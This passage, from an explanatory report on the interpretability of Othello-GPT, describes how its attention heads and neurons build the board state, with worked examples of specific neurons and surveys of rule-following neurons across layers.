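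Of the directions the heads read, the flipped direction had the largest effect on the colour they wrote. This suggests a purpose for the flipped direction, which Nanda and colleagues had been unable to find. A disc keeps the colour it had after its last flip, so a position where it flipped is the most useful one to copy from. The flipped direction makes such positions count for more in the mixture, even though the attention weights are nearly fixed.

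Heads also tend to give more weight to recent positions, and a little arithmetic shows why this helps. After White captures a disc, only Black can capture it next, so successive flips of the same disc always alternate between the players. The player who placed the disc fits into the same alternation. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the weights on these events, starting from the latest. The evidence in favour of the player responsible for the latest one is

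w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄ + …

If the weights get smaller with age, each positive term is larger than the negative term after it, so the total is always positive. The latest event therefore determines the owner, however slowly the weights fall. In the opening from the previous section, Black places a disc on D6 at move 3, White flips it at move 4 and Black flips it back at move 5. The sum after move 5 correctly gives Black as the owner.

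So a fixed attention pattern could in principle recover every owner exactly, without locating the last flip. This would require the earlier positions to have recorded all their flips correctly, and the weights of the mine and theirs heads, taken together, to decrease steadily. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in the real network, especially in its early layers.

### A disc that changes back

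One game shows how the circuit could correct a mistake about square D4, which the thesis labels D3 because it numbers columns from 0. The thesis also seems to number positions from 0, so position 16 would be the game's 17th move.

At position 16, Black captures the disc on D4, and layer 0 registers this correctly. By position 18, the layer-0 board wrongly shows D4 as white. At position 19, the board entering layer 1 also shows D4 as white, which means "theirs" because Black is about to move. The layer-1 attention heads then change the reading to "mine". Direct attribution to "D4 is mine" supports the explanation that the heads copy the colour from earlier positions, with position 16, where the disc was flipped, contributing most.

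The following weighted average shows how this might work. The readings at positions 16, 18 and 19 follow the real game, but the other two readings and all the numbers are invented. Strength is the extra effect of the flipped direction, and a positive contribution counts toward "mine".

| Position read | To move there | D4 as read there | Translated to position 19 | Weight | Strength | Contribution |
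|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Black | White, theirs | Theirs | 0.15 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 16 | White | Black, theirs, just flipped | Mine | 0.20 | 3 | +0.60 |
| 17 | Black | Black, mine | Mine | 0.20 | 1 | +0.20 |
| 18 | White | White, mine | Theirs | 0.20 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 19 | Black | White, theirs | Theirs | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

The total is +0.20, so the heads write "mine". Without its extra strength, the flip at position 16 would contribute only +0.20 and the total would be −0.20, so the mistake would remain.

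"Mine" is correct for the board just before the latest move, but White's move at position 19 has captured the disc again. The layer 1 MLP therefore writes that D4 has flipped and is now "theirs", so the reading goes from "theirs" to "mine" and back within a single layer. The original reading matched the final board only because layer 0 had the disc's earlier colour wrong.

The example also shows how the network can keep improving its boards without replaying the game. We can summarise the scheme as

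board(ℓ, t) ≈ flips by move t, applied to Σ ā(t,s) · translated board(ℓ−1, s),

where board(ℓ, t) is the estimate at position t after layer ℓ, and "translated" means that labels swap at odd distances. Every position updates its estimate at the same time, by using the previous layer's estimates. No position has to wait for a finished board. Averaging over the last ten or so moves also lets the network correct some of the mistakes that it would make by copying only the latest board.

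### How much the circuit explains

To test how well the hypothesis fits, the thesis author gave the attention layers only the residual stream's components along the "mine", "theirs" and flipped directions, plus the average stream. Over 64,000 games, the author used a probe to read the colours from the attention layer's output and compared them with the colours the same probe gives for the unmodified output, leaving out empty squares.

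The two agreed on 81.8% of the discs with all three directions and on 76.8% with the flipped direction alone, so most of what the three directions provide comes from information about where flips happened. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square.

These figures measure how well the reduced version reproduces the attention layer, including its mistakes. They aren't comparable with Garg's 81% baseline, which is the share of squares that match the true board. If each player owns about half of the discs, random guessing would give 50% agreement. The three directions close about 64% of the gap between that and perfect agreement, and the flipped direction alone closes about 54%.

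The thesis describes the circuit as a rough approximation of something more complicated. The reduced version gets nearly one disc in five wrong, and its accuracy depends heavily on the layer, the stage of the game and whether the square is on the edge of the board. The "mine" and "theirs" directions have a stronger effect on edge squares than elsewhere. This may be because an opponent can capture a disc on the edge only along that edge, and can never capture one in a corner, so flips provide less information about these squares.

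Some of the missing agreement may come from the test, because the author forgot to include a direction for a newly placed disc, which matters most for discs that have never flipped. However, because the test passes the reduced stream through the network's real OV matrices, it shows that the three directions contain most of the information the heads use to write colours, but does not separately test the rule for swapping labels or the preference for recent moves. The evidence for the swapping rule comes from the cosine similarities.

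The heads also seem to cover different regions of the board. In the first four layers, the effect of reading a flip depends on both the head and the square. Each head compresses what it reads into 64 numbers, so it can carry at most 64 independent facts. Recording who owns each of the 64 squares and whether it was recently flipped would take about twice that many, which may be why no single head copies the whole board.

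A different network provides some support for the swapping rule. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* traces one board feature in a six-layer model back to its sources, and finds a theirs head that copies ownership unchanged and a mine head that swaps it. The paper also notes that heads that copy this way may be unable to avoid retrieving outdated boards. More recent boards and signals for flipped discs then have to offset the outdated ones, and if they don't, the network may predict an illegal move.

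The training experiment by Rofin and colleagues provides less direct evidence of copying. Their network learned to represent squares that don't affect the next move partly because later positions attend to earlier ones, as we would expect if heads copy whole boards. But using the same weights at every position probably contributed more (95% interval 2.93 to 9.91, compared with 0.55 to 3.05), so copying is at most part of the reason.

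Attention has received less study than the neurons. In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics* said that existing work on Othello's rules in the network focused mainly on the neurons and circuits that carry out flips. The Previous Color Circuit leaves the flips to the MLPs.

### The board before the last move

The developer of the 6×6 network considered a similar idea in 2025, starting from the board instead of the heads. If the network has the previous board and the list of discs the latest move captured, four rules give the current board. All labels are from the point of view of the player now about to move.

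| Before the latest move | What the move did | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Theirs | Nothing, since players can't capture their own discs | Theirs |
| Mine | Captured the disc | Theirs |
| Mine | Left the disc alone | Mine |
| Empty | Placed a disc, or left the square empty | Theirs, or empty |

For occupied squares, the rules amount to a simple sum. Let the owner be +1 for "theirs" and −1 for "mine", and let "captured" be 1 or 0. Then

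owner now = owner before + 2 × captured.

The developer trained a linear probe for the previous board that was almost as accurate as one for the current board, and another probe that could find the captured discs.

This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because subtracting the captures from the current board gives the previous one. If the network has linear directions for current ownership and for captures, a linear probe can combine them to read the previous board, even if the network never uses that board. To show that the network computes the current board from the previous one, we would need evidence about which components write the previous board and which read it. The Previous Color Circuit is a hypothesis about those components.

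A network that applied the rules strictly move by move would also run into the depth limit. The developer estimated that a full 6×6 game would take 31 layers this way, while probe accuracy suggested that the network needed only about five. The developer therefore proposed that the network computes simple features for all positions in parallel and combines them in later layers. It might first guess which discs a move is likely to capture, then rule out impossible captures, such as those on empty squares, as more of the board becomes available.

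The network's move codes seem to contain the beginning of such a guess. Before any head has run, the code for a move points partly towards "theirs" on squares that the move might capture. This pattern fits the geometry of the game. A disc on B2 often has the same colour as one on A1, but the code for B2 does not mark A1 as a likely capture, because no move can capture a corner.

The two accounts are compatible, although they concern different networks. In both, the network combines an estimate of the previous board with an estimate of the latest captures, and gradually improves both estimates. The main difference is that the Previous Color Circuit account specifies the types of attention head involved and a rule for each, while the 6×6 account does not identify the heads that supply the previous board.

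## Single moves traced by hand: empty squares, ownership and flips

If attention heads supply the board from before the latest move, Othello-GPT's neurons must still add the new disc and flip the captured ones. Researchers have traced a few of these updates step by step, from a move in the input to a change in a probe's output. Two research notes from 2024 explain how the network separates empty squares from filled ones, and how one neuron changes the owner of a column of discs. The thesis project behind the Previous Color Circuit describes a neuron that flips discs along a diagonal.

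Each trace uses direct attribution to work backwards from a change in a probe reading. The researcher finds the component that contributes most to the change, then examines that component's inputs. To find out what a neuron responds to in general, the researcher compares its weights with the probe directions. Nanda did this in 2023 for neuron L5N1393, whose input weights match the probe directions for "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine".

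This section uses the square names from the original studies. The thesis numbers the columns from 0, and the two notes probably do too. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) repeats a rule from one of the notes with the same square names, on a board whose columns run from 0 to 7. With this numbering, the four starting squares are D3, D4, E3 and E4, and A4 is the square that Li and colleagues call A5.

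### Empty squares

The list of moves alone shows which squares are empty. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues showed that the heads in layer 0 supply most of this information. For each move m and each of these heads, they computed

played(m) = O V e(m),

where e(m) is the code for the move. This is the vector that the head writes when it reads that move. If the vector means "someone has played here", it should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares, with the best-matching head for each, was −0.862, and −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

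They also took 4,569 partial games that contained a certain move and replaced that move with another legal one. Different heads reacted depending on which player had made the original move, as we would expect if some heads read only one player's moves. A probe could tell empty squares from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy before the heads had run and 98.9% afterward.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the first of the 2024 notes, works out which component handles which move. Its main example is B3 in game 0, the first of 50 test games, where a player fills B3 on move 30. After layer 0, the "B3 is empty" reading is high up to move 29 and low from move 30, and later layers only increase the difference. The heads account for the reading at every move except move 30. The drop at move 30 comes from the move code, the neurons or both. A second example, B5 on move 11 of the same game,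 suggests that the neurons cause it.

Of layer 0's 2,048 neurons, L0N1442 stands out on move 30, when it pushes the reading strongly away from "B3 is empty". It does this on no other move in the game. In another game, it does so on the move that fills B3. OthelloScope, an online catalogue of what activates each neuron, shows the same pattern across all 50 games. L0N1198 does the same for B5.

The author then looked for a "move detector" for every other square. For each move in game 0, the candidate was the neuron that contributed most strongly against "empty" for the square just played. Its contribution had to be more than 100 times the average size for a layer-0 neuron, and it could not make a large contribution for that square on other moves. Exactly one neuron per square met both criteria. Sometimes a second neuron was strong enough but also activated for other squares. The author checked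 by hand that the same neurons matched the same squares in about 20 games.

A move detector gets its input almost entirely from the move code. The heads contribute nothing systematic to it, and the code for the move's place in the game doesn't matter. The chain for a square just played is therefore very short:

```
B3 in the record → code for B3 → L0N1442 activates → "B3 is empty" falls
```

It is odd that the network needs a neuron here, because the code for B3 could have pointed away from "B3 is empty" from the start, which would have made L0N1442 unnecessary. The note suggests that the network may store the same fact twice because it has room to spare, with only 60 playable squares and 512 dimensions in the stream.

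A later experiment on a different network suggests that the extra step matters. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer model on a 6×6 board and replaced its MLP layers with transcoders. Some layer-0 features were move detectors. At a point in one game where the latest move was on square 32 (the squares are numbered from 0 to 35), Zhang swapped the activations of the features for squares 32 and 18. The total probability of the two moves that were legal only after a move on 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move that was legal only after a move on 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

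The move code for square 32 remained in the residual stream, so the later layers must have relied mainly on the detectors. This test covers only one position in one game, but neither of the 2024 notes includes a causal test of this kind.

### Squares filled on earlier moves

After the next move, the code for B3 is one position back, and only a head can carry it forward. To find out which head does so, the author split the "B3 is empty" reading at move 31 by head. Most of the drop came from head 0.2, and the same was true of the previous move's square in 20 other games. The head's contribution is a sum over the positions it reads,

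Σ a(31,s) · [d · O V x(s)],

where d is the direction for "B3 is empty". The attention weight a(31,s) is largest at s = 30, because head 0.2 mostly reads one move back. The part in brackets also peaks at s = 30, because that is where the stream contains the code for B3. Head 0.3 mostly reads two moves back and does the same for the square filled two moves ago.

The evidence for older moves is indirect. In all eight heads of layer 0, the part in brackets peaks at the move that filled the square, so any of them could carry the signal if its attention reached that far. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 spread their attention over all moves at odd distances, and head 0.6 over all moves at even distances of two or more. Together, these three heads could cover the whole game, but the author did not test this.

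The note lists the heads for even distances as 0.3 and 0.6 in its main text but as 0.3 and 0.5 in its summary. The main text is probably right, because Nanda and colleagues also group 0.3 with 0.6 (if they count heads from 1), and head 0.5 has a different role in the ownership trace below.

The distances also explain why two papers in the previous section seemed to label their heads in opposite ways. Moves at odd distances belong to the player about to move, so heads 0.0, 0.2 and 0.7 are "mine" heads in this report's terms. Nanda and colleagues say these heads attend to "your" moves, so in that passage they must be using "my" and "your" from the point of view of the player who has just moved. With the labels converted, layer 0 of Li and colleagues' network has three "mine" heads and two "theirs" heads, as in Hazineh and colleagues' network.

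The division of labour between heads and neurons may also explain some of the errors that remain after the heads have run, which average less than one per board. The move detectors have not yet run at that stage, so the probe may often still classify the square just played as empty, which alone would cause up to one error per board.

Some features in Zhang's network indicate that nobody has played on a square yet. One is active until square 19 appears in the record. When Zhang set it to zero at a single early position, the probability of a move on 19 fell from 40.5% to 21.4%. The network therefore seems to use "still empty" as a separate signal when it predicts moves.

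### One neuron and the column below A4

Ownership is harder to trace because it depends on captures. The second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from the sixth move of game 0, where a player fills A4. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs", and after layer 1 it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs".

The reading along "C4 is mine" after layer 1 is the sum of three parts, with negative numbers counting towards "theirs":

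| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Stream entering layer 1 | −0.065 |
| Layer 1 heads | +0.193 |
| Layer 1 neurons | −0.767 |
| Total | −0.639 |

Only the ratios between these numbers matter, because the scale depends on how the author normalised the probe. The neurons clearly cause the change. The heads push slightly the other way, which fits the Previous Color Circuit if A4 has just captured C4. In that case C4 was "mine" on the previous board, and the heads would be copying that earlier state.

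Neuron L1N421 has the largest share, accounting for about 37% of the change in C4's reading. Its output weights point away from "mine" on B4, C4 and D4, so it pushes all three squares towards "theirs" whenever it activates.

To find out what activated L1N421, the author split its input in the same way. The move and position codes contributed 0.998, the layer-0 heads 1.504, the layer-0 neurons 1.121 and the layer-1 heads −0.081. Nearly all of the layer-0 neurons' share came from L0N260, the move detector for A4. The move code and the detector both signal that someone has just played A4, and together they supply

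(0.998 + 1.121) / (0.998 + 1.504 + 1.121 − 0.081) ≈ 60%

of the input. Multiplying this by L1N421's share of the change gives 0.60 × 0.37 ≈ 0.22. The chain from A4 through L1N421 to C4 therefore explains between 20% and 25% of the change in the reading.

At this point, the rule seemed to be that a move on A4 turns the column below it into "theirs". This is not always true in Othello, because a move on A4 may flip discs only along the row or a diagonal. The author therefore checked what L1N421 does when the column doesn't flip. In 13 of the 50 test games, B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after A4. In six of these games, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed off. In the other seven, both squares were filled and at least one was "mine", but the neuron still activated.

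Under the corrected rule, L1N421 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just filled A4 and both B4 and C4 are filled. The neuron's behavior matched this rule in all 50 games. The rule doesn't need to check D4 because it is a starting square and is never empty.

The rule makes sense as a simple test for a capture. A move on A4 can capture down the column only if B4 and C4 are both filled, and even then a capture isn't certain. Like the shortcut for Black's D6 in the worked opening, the rule uses only which squares are filled, so the network can apply it before computing who owns them.

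### How an empty B4 blocks the neuron

The note also compares game 0 with game 11 to trace how L1N421 stays off when B4 is empty. In game 11, a player fills A4 on move 29 while B4 is still empty.

| Input to L1N421 | Game 0, B4 filled | Game 11, B4 empty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move and position codes | 0.998 | 1.16 | +0.16 |
| Layer 0 heads | 1.504 | 0.20 | −1.30 |
| Layer 0 neurons | 1.121 | −0.58 | −1.70 |
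| Layer 1 heads | −0.081 | −0.305 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 | −3.06 |

The neuron's constant term is not included. The A4 detector L0N260 pushes L1N421 toward activating in both games, but in game 11 L0N377 pushes harder in the opposite direction. L0N377 activates in all five test games where A4 comes before B4, and in no others.

L0N377 gets similar input from the move code in both games, and the difference comes from heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. When B4 is already in the record, these heads carry a strong negative signal from its position, which keeps L0N377 off. Their attention patterns hardly differ between games. The signal is strong because of what the heads write when they read B4. After a move on A4, there are two cases:

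```
B4 filled:  heads carry a negative signal from B4 → L0N377 off
            → L1N421 on → B4, C4 and D4 pushed towards "theirs"

B4 empty:   no B4 to read → L0N377 on
            → L1N421 off → no push from this neuron
```

Unlike the other five heads in layer 0, these three aren't limited to reading one player's moves. That fits their role here, because B4 counts as filled whoever played it.

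L0N377 may be only part of the explanation. The direct contribution from the layer-0 heads also falls by 1.30 between the two games, compared with 1.70 for the neurons. The note does not explain this contribution, which comes about equally from all eight heads in game 0. It could be a second signal that B4 is filled, but the two positions also differ in many other ways.

The same question is open for C4. In one test game, B4 was filled, C4 was empty and L1N421 stayed off. L0N377 was off too, so something else must have blocked L1N421, and the author did not look for it.

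### When the rule is wrong

The seven games where L1N421 activates by mistake show what happens in the network when a rule that is usually right fails. In the note, a reading counts as "theirs" or "mine" if the probe gives it a probability above 0.8, and as unclear otherwise.

| Game | Move | Square that is really "mine" | Reading after each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | C4 | Theirs after 1, unclear after 2, mine after 3 |
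| 12 | 51 | C4 | Theirs after 2, unclear after 3, mine after 4 |
| 23 | 26 | B4 and C4 | Theirs after 2, unclear after 3, mine after 4 |
| 26 | 12 | B4 | Theirs after 0, unclear after 1 and 2, mine after 3 |
| 26 | 12 | C4 | Unclear after 0 to 2, mine after 3 |
| 32 | 55 | C4 | Unclear after 0 to 2, mine after 3 |
| 39 | 58 | C4 | Theirs after 0, unclear after 1 and 2, mine after 3 |
| 47 | 41 | C4 | Unclear after 0, mine after 1 |

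Every reading is right by layer 4, but how much harm L1N421 does before then is less clear. In games 26 and 39, a square already reads "theirs" after layer 0, before L1N421 has run. In game 47, the reading becomes correct in layer 1, so other components outweigh the neuron immediately. The author believes the mistakes delay the correct answer. Switching L1N421 off would test this by showing whether the readings settle sooner.

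The neuron activated in 44 games. It was right about B4 in 42 of them and about C4 in 37. The layout of the column explains the difference. B4 can stay "mine" only if the discs below it are also "mine" all the way to an empty square or the edge, because any opposing disc there would complete a capture. C4 is filled, and D4 and E4 are starting squares, so this takes at least four of the player's own discs in a row. C4 can stay "mine" more easily, because a move on A4 captures nothing in the column if B4 already belonged to the opponent.

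L1N421 is at least 84% accurate on each of these squares, making it an example of the usually correct rules that could explain the fluctuating readings described earlier. The author suggests that the network adds up a great many such rules. L1N421 covers one column next to one edge, so the network would need separate neurons for similar captures elsewhere.

### A diagonal that ends at C2

Jim Maar's 2025 paper *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes a neuron whose rule takes ownership into account. This neuron is responsible for the last step of the previous section's example, where layer 1 registers the capture of the disc on D4 (D3 in this section's labels).

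Direct attribution traces the "D3 is flipped" reading to neuron L1N1411. According to its input weights, it activates when a player has just placed a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and the captured line ends at C2, which is already "theirs". Its output weights mark the captured discs as flipped.

```
     2 3 4 5 6 7
  C  T . . . . .      T  closing disc, already "theirs"
  D  . c . . . .      c  captured in every case
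  E  . . c . . .      x  possible squares for the new disc
  F  . . . x . .
  G  . . . . x .
  H  . . . . . x
```

A move that captures towards C2 from this side has to be on F5, G6 or H7, because D3 and E4 are starting squares and always hold discs. One neuron can cover all three squares. Its weighted sum can include a positive term for each, and at most one term will apply because each turn adds only one new disc.

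L1N1411 is much closer to the real capture rule than L1N421, because it depends on who owns the disc at the far end of the line. It therefore needs an estimate of the board, which layer 0 and the layer-1 heads must supply first. If that estimate has the wrong owner for C2, L1N1411 can miss a capture or register one that never happened. L1N421 doesn't depend on that estimate, but it makes more mistakes of its own.

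Maar examined two randomly chosen cases in which a disc's reading changed from "not flipped" to "flipped". In both, a single neuron caused the change, and its weights looked as expected. In the case where that neuron was L1N1411, Maar also ran an ablation, keeping only the neurons assigned to the capture rules that applied and replacing the others' activations with their averages. The reading still changed to "flipped", but the same test failed when Maar extended it to flips in general.

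Both the input and output weights of a neuron matter for understanding what it does. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose activity best matched "G2 has just flipped". Two of them updated G2's owner to "theirs". The other two had other functions involving G2 but did not update its owner.

### Other routes to the same reading

Following only the largest contribution at each step leaves out all the others. In game 0, between 75% and 80% of the change in C4's reading lies outside the traced chain. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, together provide a further 30% of what layer 1's neurons contribute. Both are rarely active and push several squares below A4 towards "theirs". At least three neurons therefore respond to much the same event, and removing L1N421 alone might change little.

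Singh and colleagues tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions for each square from the stream after layer 5 and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing among three labels. So there seems to be only one linear copy of the board at that point, though many components can contribute to it. This helps direct attribution, since a probe should register all of their contributions, but it doesn't show which components the network could do without.

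Head 2.5 in the 6×6 network, which seems to repeat layer 0's work on D5, raises the same question. *othello gpt 1* (2025) proposes removing the head to see whether the board or the predictions get worse, but does not run the test. The two 2024 notes don't include ablations either, so they show that their circuits contribute to a reading, but not that the network depends on them.

The number of games also limits how far the rules can be generalised. Even if the 50 games are a random sample, a rule with no exceptions in them could still fail in up to about 6% of games, at 95% confidence. Parts of a rule may rest on far fewer games. The claim that an empty C4 keeps L1N421 off when B4 is filled is based on one game, and the claim about B4 on five.

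The ownership note started from the earliest move in game 0 where a reading came close to changing sides between layers, and followed the neuron with the largest effect, so that neuron is likely to have a stronger and simpler effect than most. Singh and colleagues, who tried to fit rules to neurons throughout the network, concluded that layers 0 to 4, which include the layer 1 neurons L1N421 and L1N1411, mostly seem to build the board in a more distributed way.

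## Surveys of all the neurons: which ones follow a rule

Othello-GPT has 16,384 neurons. The hand traces covered only a few, mostly ones that stood out in one game. Two groups have searched the whole network for neurons that follow simple rules. Most of the neurons they found are in the later layers, where they detect board patterns. Together, these neurons cover most of the patterns that can occur in a game, but more than half of the neurons in layer 5 still have no short description. Square names in this section again number the columns from 0.

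### A neuron for one diagonal

Nanda found neuron L5N1393 in 2023 by comparing two versions of a game that differed only in the 30th move. C0 was a legal next move if the 30th move was H0, but not if it was G0. When Nanda copied this one neuron's activation from the H0 version into the G0 version, it recovered 75% of the difference in C0's score.

To see what activates the neuron, Nanda took the 30 positions with the highest activations out of about 3,000. In all of them, D1 was "theirs" and E2 was "mine". The neuron's input weights also pick out an empty C0, and the three conditions together form a board pattern for C0.

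About 64% of the neuron's input weights lie along the probe's directions for the board. Those directions span about 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions, so random weights would score about 24% if the figure is a share of squared length. The neuron clearly reads the board, but the other 36% may respond to information that the probe doesn't cover.

Nanda also compared the neuron's activations in positions with and without the pattern. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but the neuron stayed off in many positions that had it. So the three conditions seem necessary but not sufficient, and Nanda suspected a narrower rule without identifying it. The neuron strongly raises the score for C0, as expected, but it also slightly raises the score for D1, even though D1 already holds a disc.

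A neuron that promotes a move can look as if it updates the board. Wong describes this overlap in the smaller model, and Nanda found it too. Several layer 4 neurons at first seemed to mark a certain square as empty, but their outputs matched the unembedding vectors even more closely, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

### How many patterns there are

L5N1393 covers one pattern, so it helps to know how many there are. Each pattern takes up a stretch of at least three neighbouring squares on a line. A line of L squares contains L − m + 1 stretches of length m. Adding these up for m = 3 to L gives (L−1)(L−2)/2 stretches, and the empty square can be at either end, so the line has

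(L−1)(L−2) patterns.

| Squares in the line | Lines of this length | Patterns per line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 42 | 756 |
| 7 | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| | | | **1,036** |

The 18 longest lines are the rows, the columns and the two main diagonals.

The patterns that start on one of the four central squares can never occur, because those squares hold discs from the beginning. A direction with r squares beyond the starting square allows r − 1 patterns (none if r is 0). A central square has three squares beyond it in five directions and four in the other three, so it starts 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 19 patterns. Removing the 76 patterns that start on the four central squares leaves 960.

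### Neurons that detect the patterns

The first survey, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), tested whether neurons act as pattern detectors. It counted a neuron as "on" when its activation passed a threshold, and compared this with the patterns present in 60,000 board positions. A neuron could detect a group of patterns, provided it was on whenever any of them was present and off when none was.

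They scored each neuron with F1, which we can write as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For example, if a neuron's patterns are present in 1,000 positions, and the neuron is on in 990 of those and in 10 others, its F1 is 0.99. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99.

Some neurons are active at every move. Since nearly every position has a legal move, these neurons perfectly but trivially "detect" the group of all patterns. To exclude them, the survey counted only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal.

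A single neuron can detect several patterns on one line because its weighted sum can express alternatives as well as requirements. For example, an invented neuron for C0 covers two patterns on L5N1393's diagonal, one with a single opposing disc and one with two. "C0 is empty" and "D1 is theirs" each add 3 to the sum, "E2 is mine" adds 2, "E2 is theirs" and "F3 is mine" each add 1, and a constant subtracts 7.

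| C0 | D1 | E2 | F3 | Sum | Is C0 legal along this line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Theirs | Mine | Empty | 1 | Yes |
| Empty | Theirs | Theirs | Mine | 1 | Yes |
| Empty | Theirs | Theirs | Empty | 0 | No |
| Empty | Theirs | Empty | Mine | 0 | No |
| Empty | Mine | Mine | Mine | −1 | No |

The neuron is on only when one of the two patterns is present.

In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each promote a single move detect 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns with an F1 above 0.99. When Lin and colleagues also included other neurons and lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9, the share detected rose to 90.6%.

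Coverage may be higher than this, because the total of 1,036 includes the 76 impossible patterns. The network can't predict a move on a central square, so no single-move neuron should promote one. If Lin and colleagues divided by 1,036, the neurons detect about 779 of the 960 possible patterns, or 81%, and the looser figure would rise to 98%. The second correction is less certain because adding an impossible pattern to a neuron's group never lowers its F1. If they already excluded the impossible patterns, their percentages need no correction. They write that each square has 15 to 18 patterns, which is true of the 60 playable squares but not of the central ones, so it is unclear which total they used.

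The output weights of pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 favor the move that their patterns make legal, but in layer 7 they push strongly against it. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on random games, where every legal move should get the same probability. If each pattern neuron added 2 to a move's score, a move that three patterns make legal would score 4 more than a move with one pattern, and the network would give it about 55 times the probability. Neurons that subtract from the scores of moves with strong support could even this out.

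### Turning a neuron into a tree

Lin and colleagues looked for one kind of rule, which they had chosen in advance. In the second survey, in 2025, Singh and colleagues used an algorithm to find a rule for each neuron. They trained a regression tree to predict the neuron's activation from facts about the game. The tree is a series of at most four yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question. Its prediction is the average activation in the training positions with the same answers.

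The tree can split on 320 yes-or-no questions: whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "theirs" or empty (192 questions), whether it was just played (64), and whether the latest move flipped it (64). Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games and required at least 50 examples for every prediction, to keep the trees from memorising rare positions.

This is a possible tree for the invented neuron above, with invented activations:

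```
Is D1 theirs?
├─ no  → 0.0
└─ yes → Is C0 empty?
         ├─ no  → 0.0
         └─ yes → Is E2 theirs?
                  ├─ yes → Is F3 mine?
                  │        ├─ yes → 0.9
                  │        └─ no  → 0.0
                  └─ no  → Is E2 empty?
                           ├─ yes → 0.0
                           └─ no  → 1.0
```

To turn the tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues first split its predictions into "on" and "off". They used Otsu's method, which picks the dividing line that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. Here, 0.9 and 1.0 are "on". Each path to an "on" value becomes a list of conditions joined by AND, and OR joins the paths:

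(C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 theirs AND F3 mine)

The tree tests whether E2 is "theirs" and whether it is empty, but not whether it is "mine". Both tests come out false, and a clean-up step rewrites the two results as "E2 is mine".

Singh and colleagues published a tool for searching these rules, which takes a board pattern and returns the neurons whose rules that pattern satisfies. Their example is the pattern that Nanda found for L5N1393.

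### How well the trees fit

Singh and colleagues measured the fit of a tree with R²,

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activation).

A tree that always predicted the neuron's average activation would have an R² of 0, and a perfect tree would have an R² of 1. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7. Neurons with good trees were most common in layers 5 and 6. This fits the earlier evidence that the network has mostly finished computing the board by then and is choosing the legal moves.

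At an R² of 0.7, the tree's typical error is still √0.3, or about 55%, of the neuron's standard deviation. A neuron can pass this test even if its activation also depends on something outside the tree.

The trees did better than two simpler methods, lasso regression and RIPPER. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of the same 320 facts and sets most of the weights to zero. A weighted sum handles AND badly, because it predicts two-thirds of the full activation for a position that meets two of three conditions, when the neuron should be off. RIPPER builds a list of short AND rules for when a neuron is on. Singh and colleagues compared it with trees that also predicted only on or off, counting a neuron as on when its activation was more than a tenth of its highest.

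Neither comparison includes a weighted sum followed by the GELU curve. This may be the most natural alternative, because neurons compute exactly this from the stream, and the stream encodes the board almost linearly. Such a formula could also describe a neuron that depends on many squares, which a tree with four questions can't describe.

A tree that fits a neuron well might still use the wrong facts, because the states of neighbouring squares are correlated. So Singh and colleagues checked the trees against the neurons' input weights. For each neuron, they listed the facts whose probe directions matched those weights unusually well. They then measured the fraction of these facts that the tree used, and the number of facts on both lists as a fraction of all the facts on either. If the weights match four facts, and the tree uses three of them plus one other, the scores are 3/4 and 3/5. Trees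 beat the other methods on both measures. They also worked about equally well when given the probe's readings instead of the true board, as we would expect if the neurons read the same directions as the probe.

Lin and colleagues measured the share of patterns that have a neuron, while Singh and colleagues measured how many of the neurons follow a rule, as a share of the total. Layers 4 to 6 contain 6,144 neurons, so even if all 610 pattern neurons were in those layers, they would make up only 10% of the total. A small minority of neurons can therefore cover most of the rule for legal moves while most of the others remain unexplained.

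### Clock neurons

Some neurons' activations depend mostly on the move number rather than on which moves the players have made. Lin and colleagues call these clock neurons. One example is L0N18, whose activation depends on the phase of the game. These neurons seem to get their signal from the positional embeddings.

The move number helps predict which moves are legal. For example, a corner is three steps from the nearest starting disc, and each new disc must touch an existing one, so at least two other moves must come first. In random games, corner and edge moves remain rare for some time after that. Lin and colleagues suggest that clock neurons raise or lower the scores of such moves depending on the stage of the game, but they have not worked out how later components use these neurons.

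A neuron with a low R² may still follow a simple rule. Singh and colleagues' trees would probably describe a clock neuron badly, for example, because the move number is not among the 320 facts and a tree can't estimate it well by checking whether four squares are filled.

### Many local rules or one algorithm

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than using a single short algorithm. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

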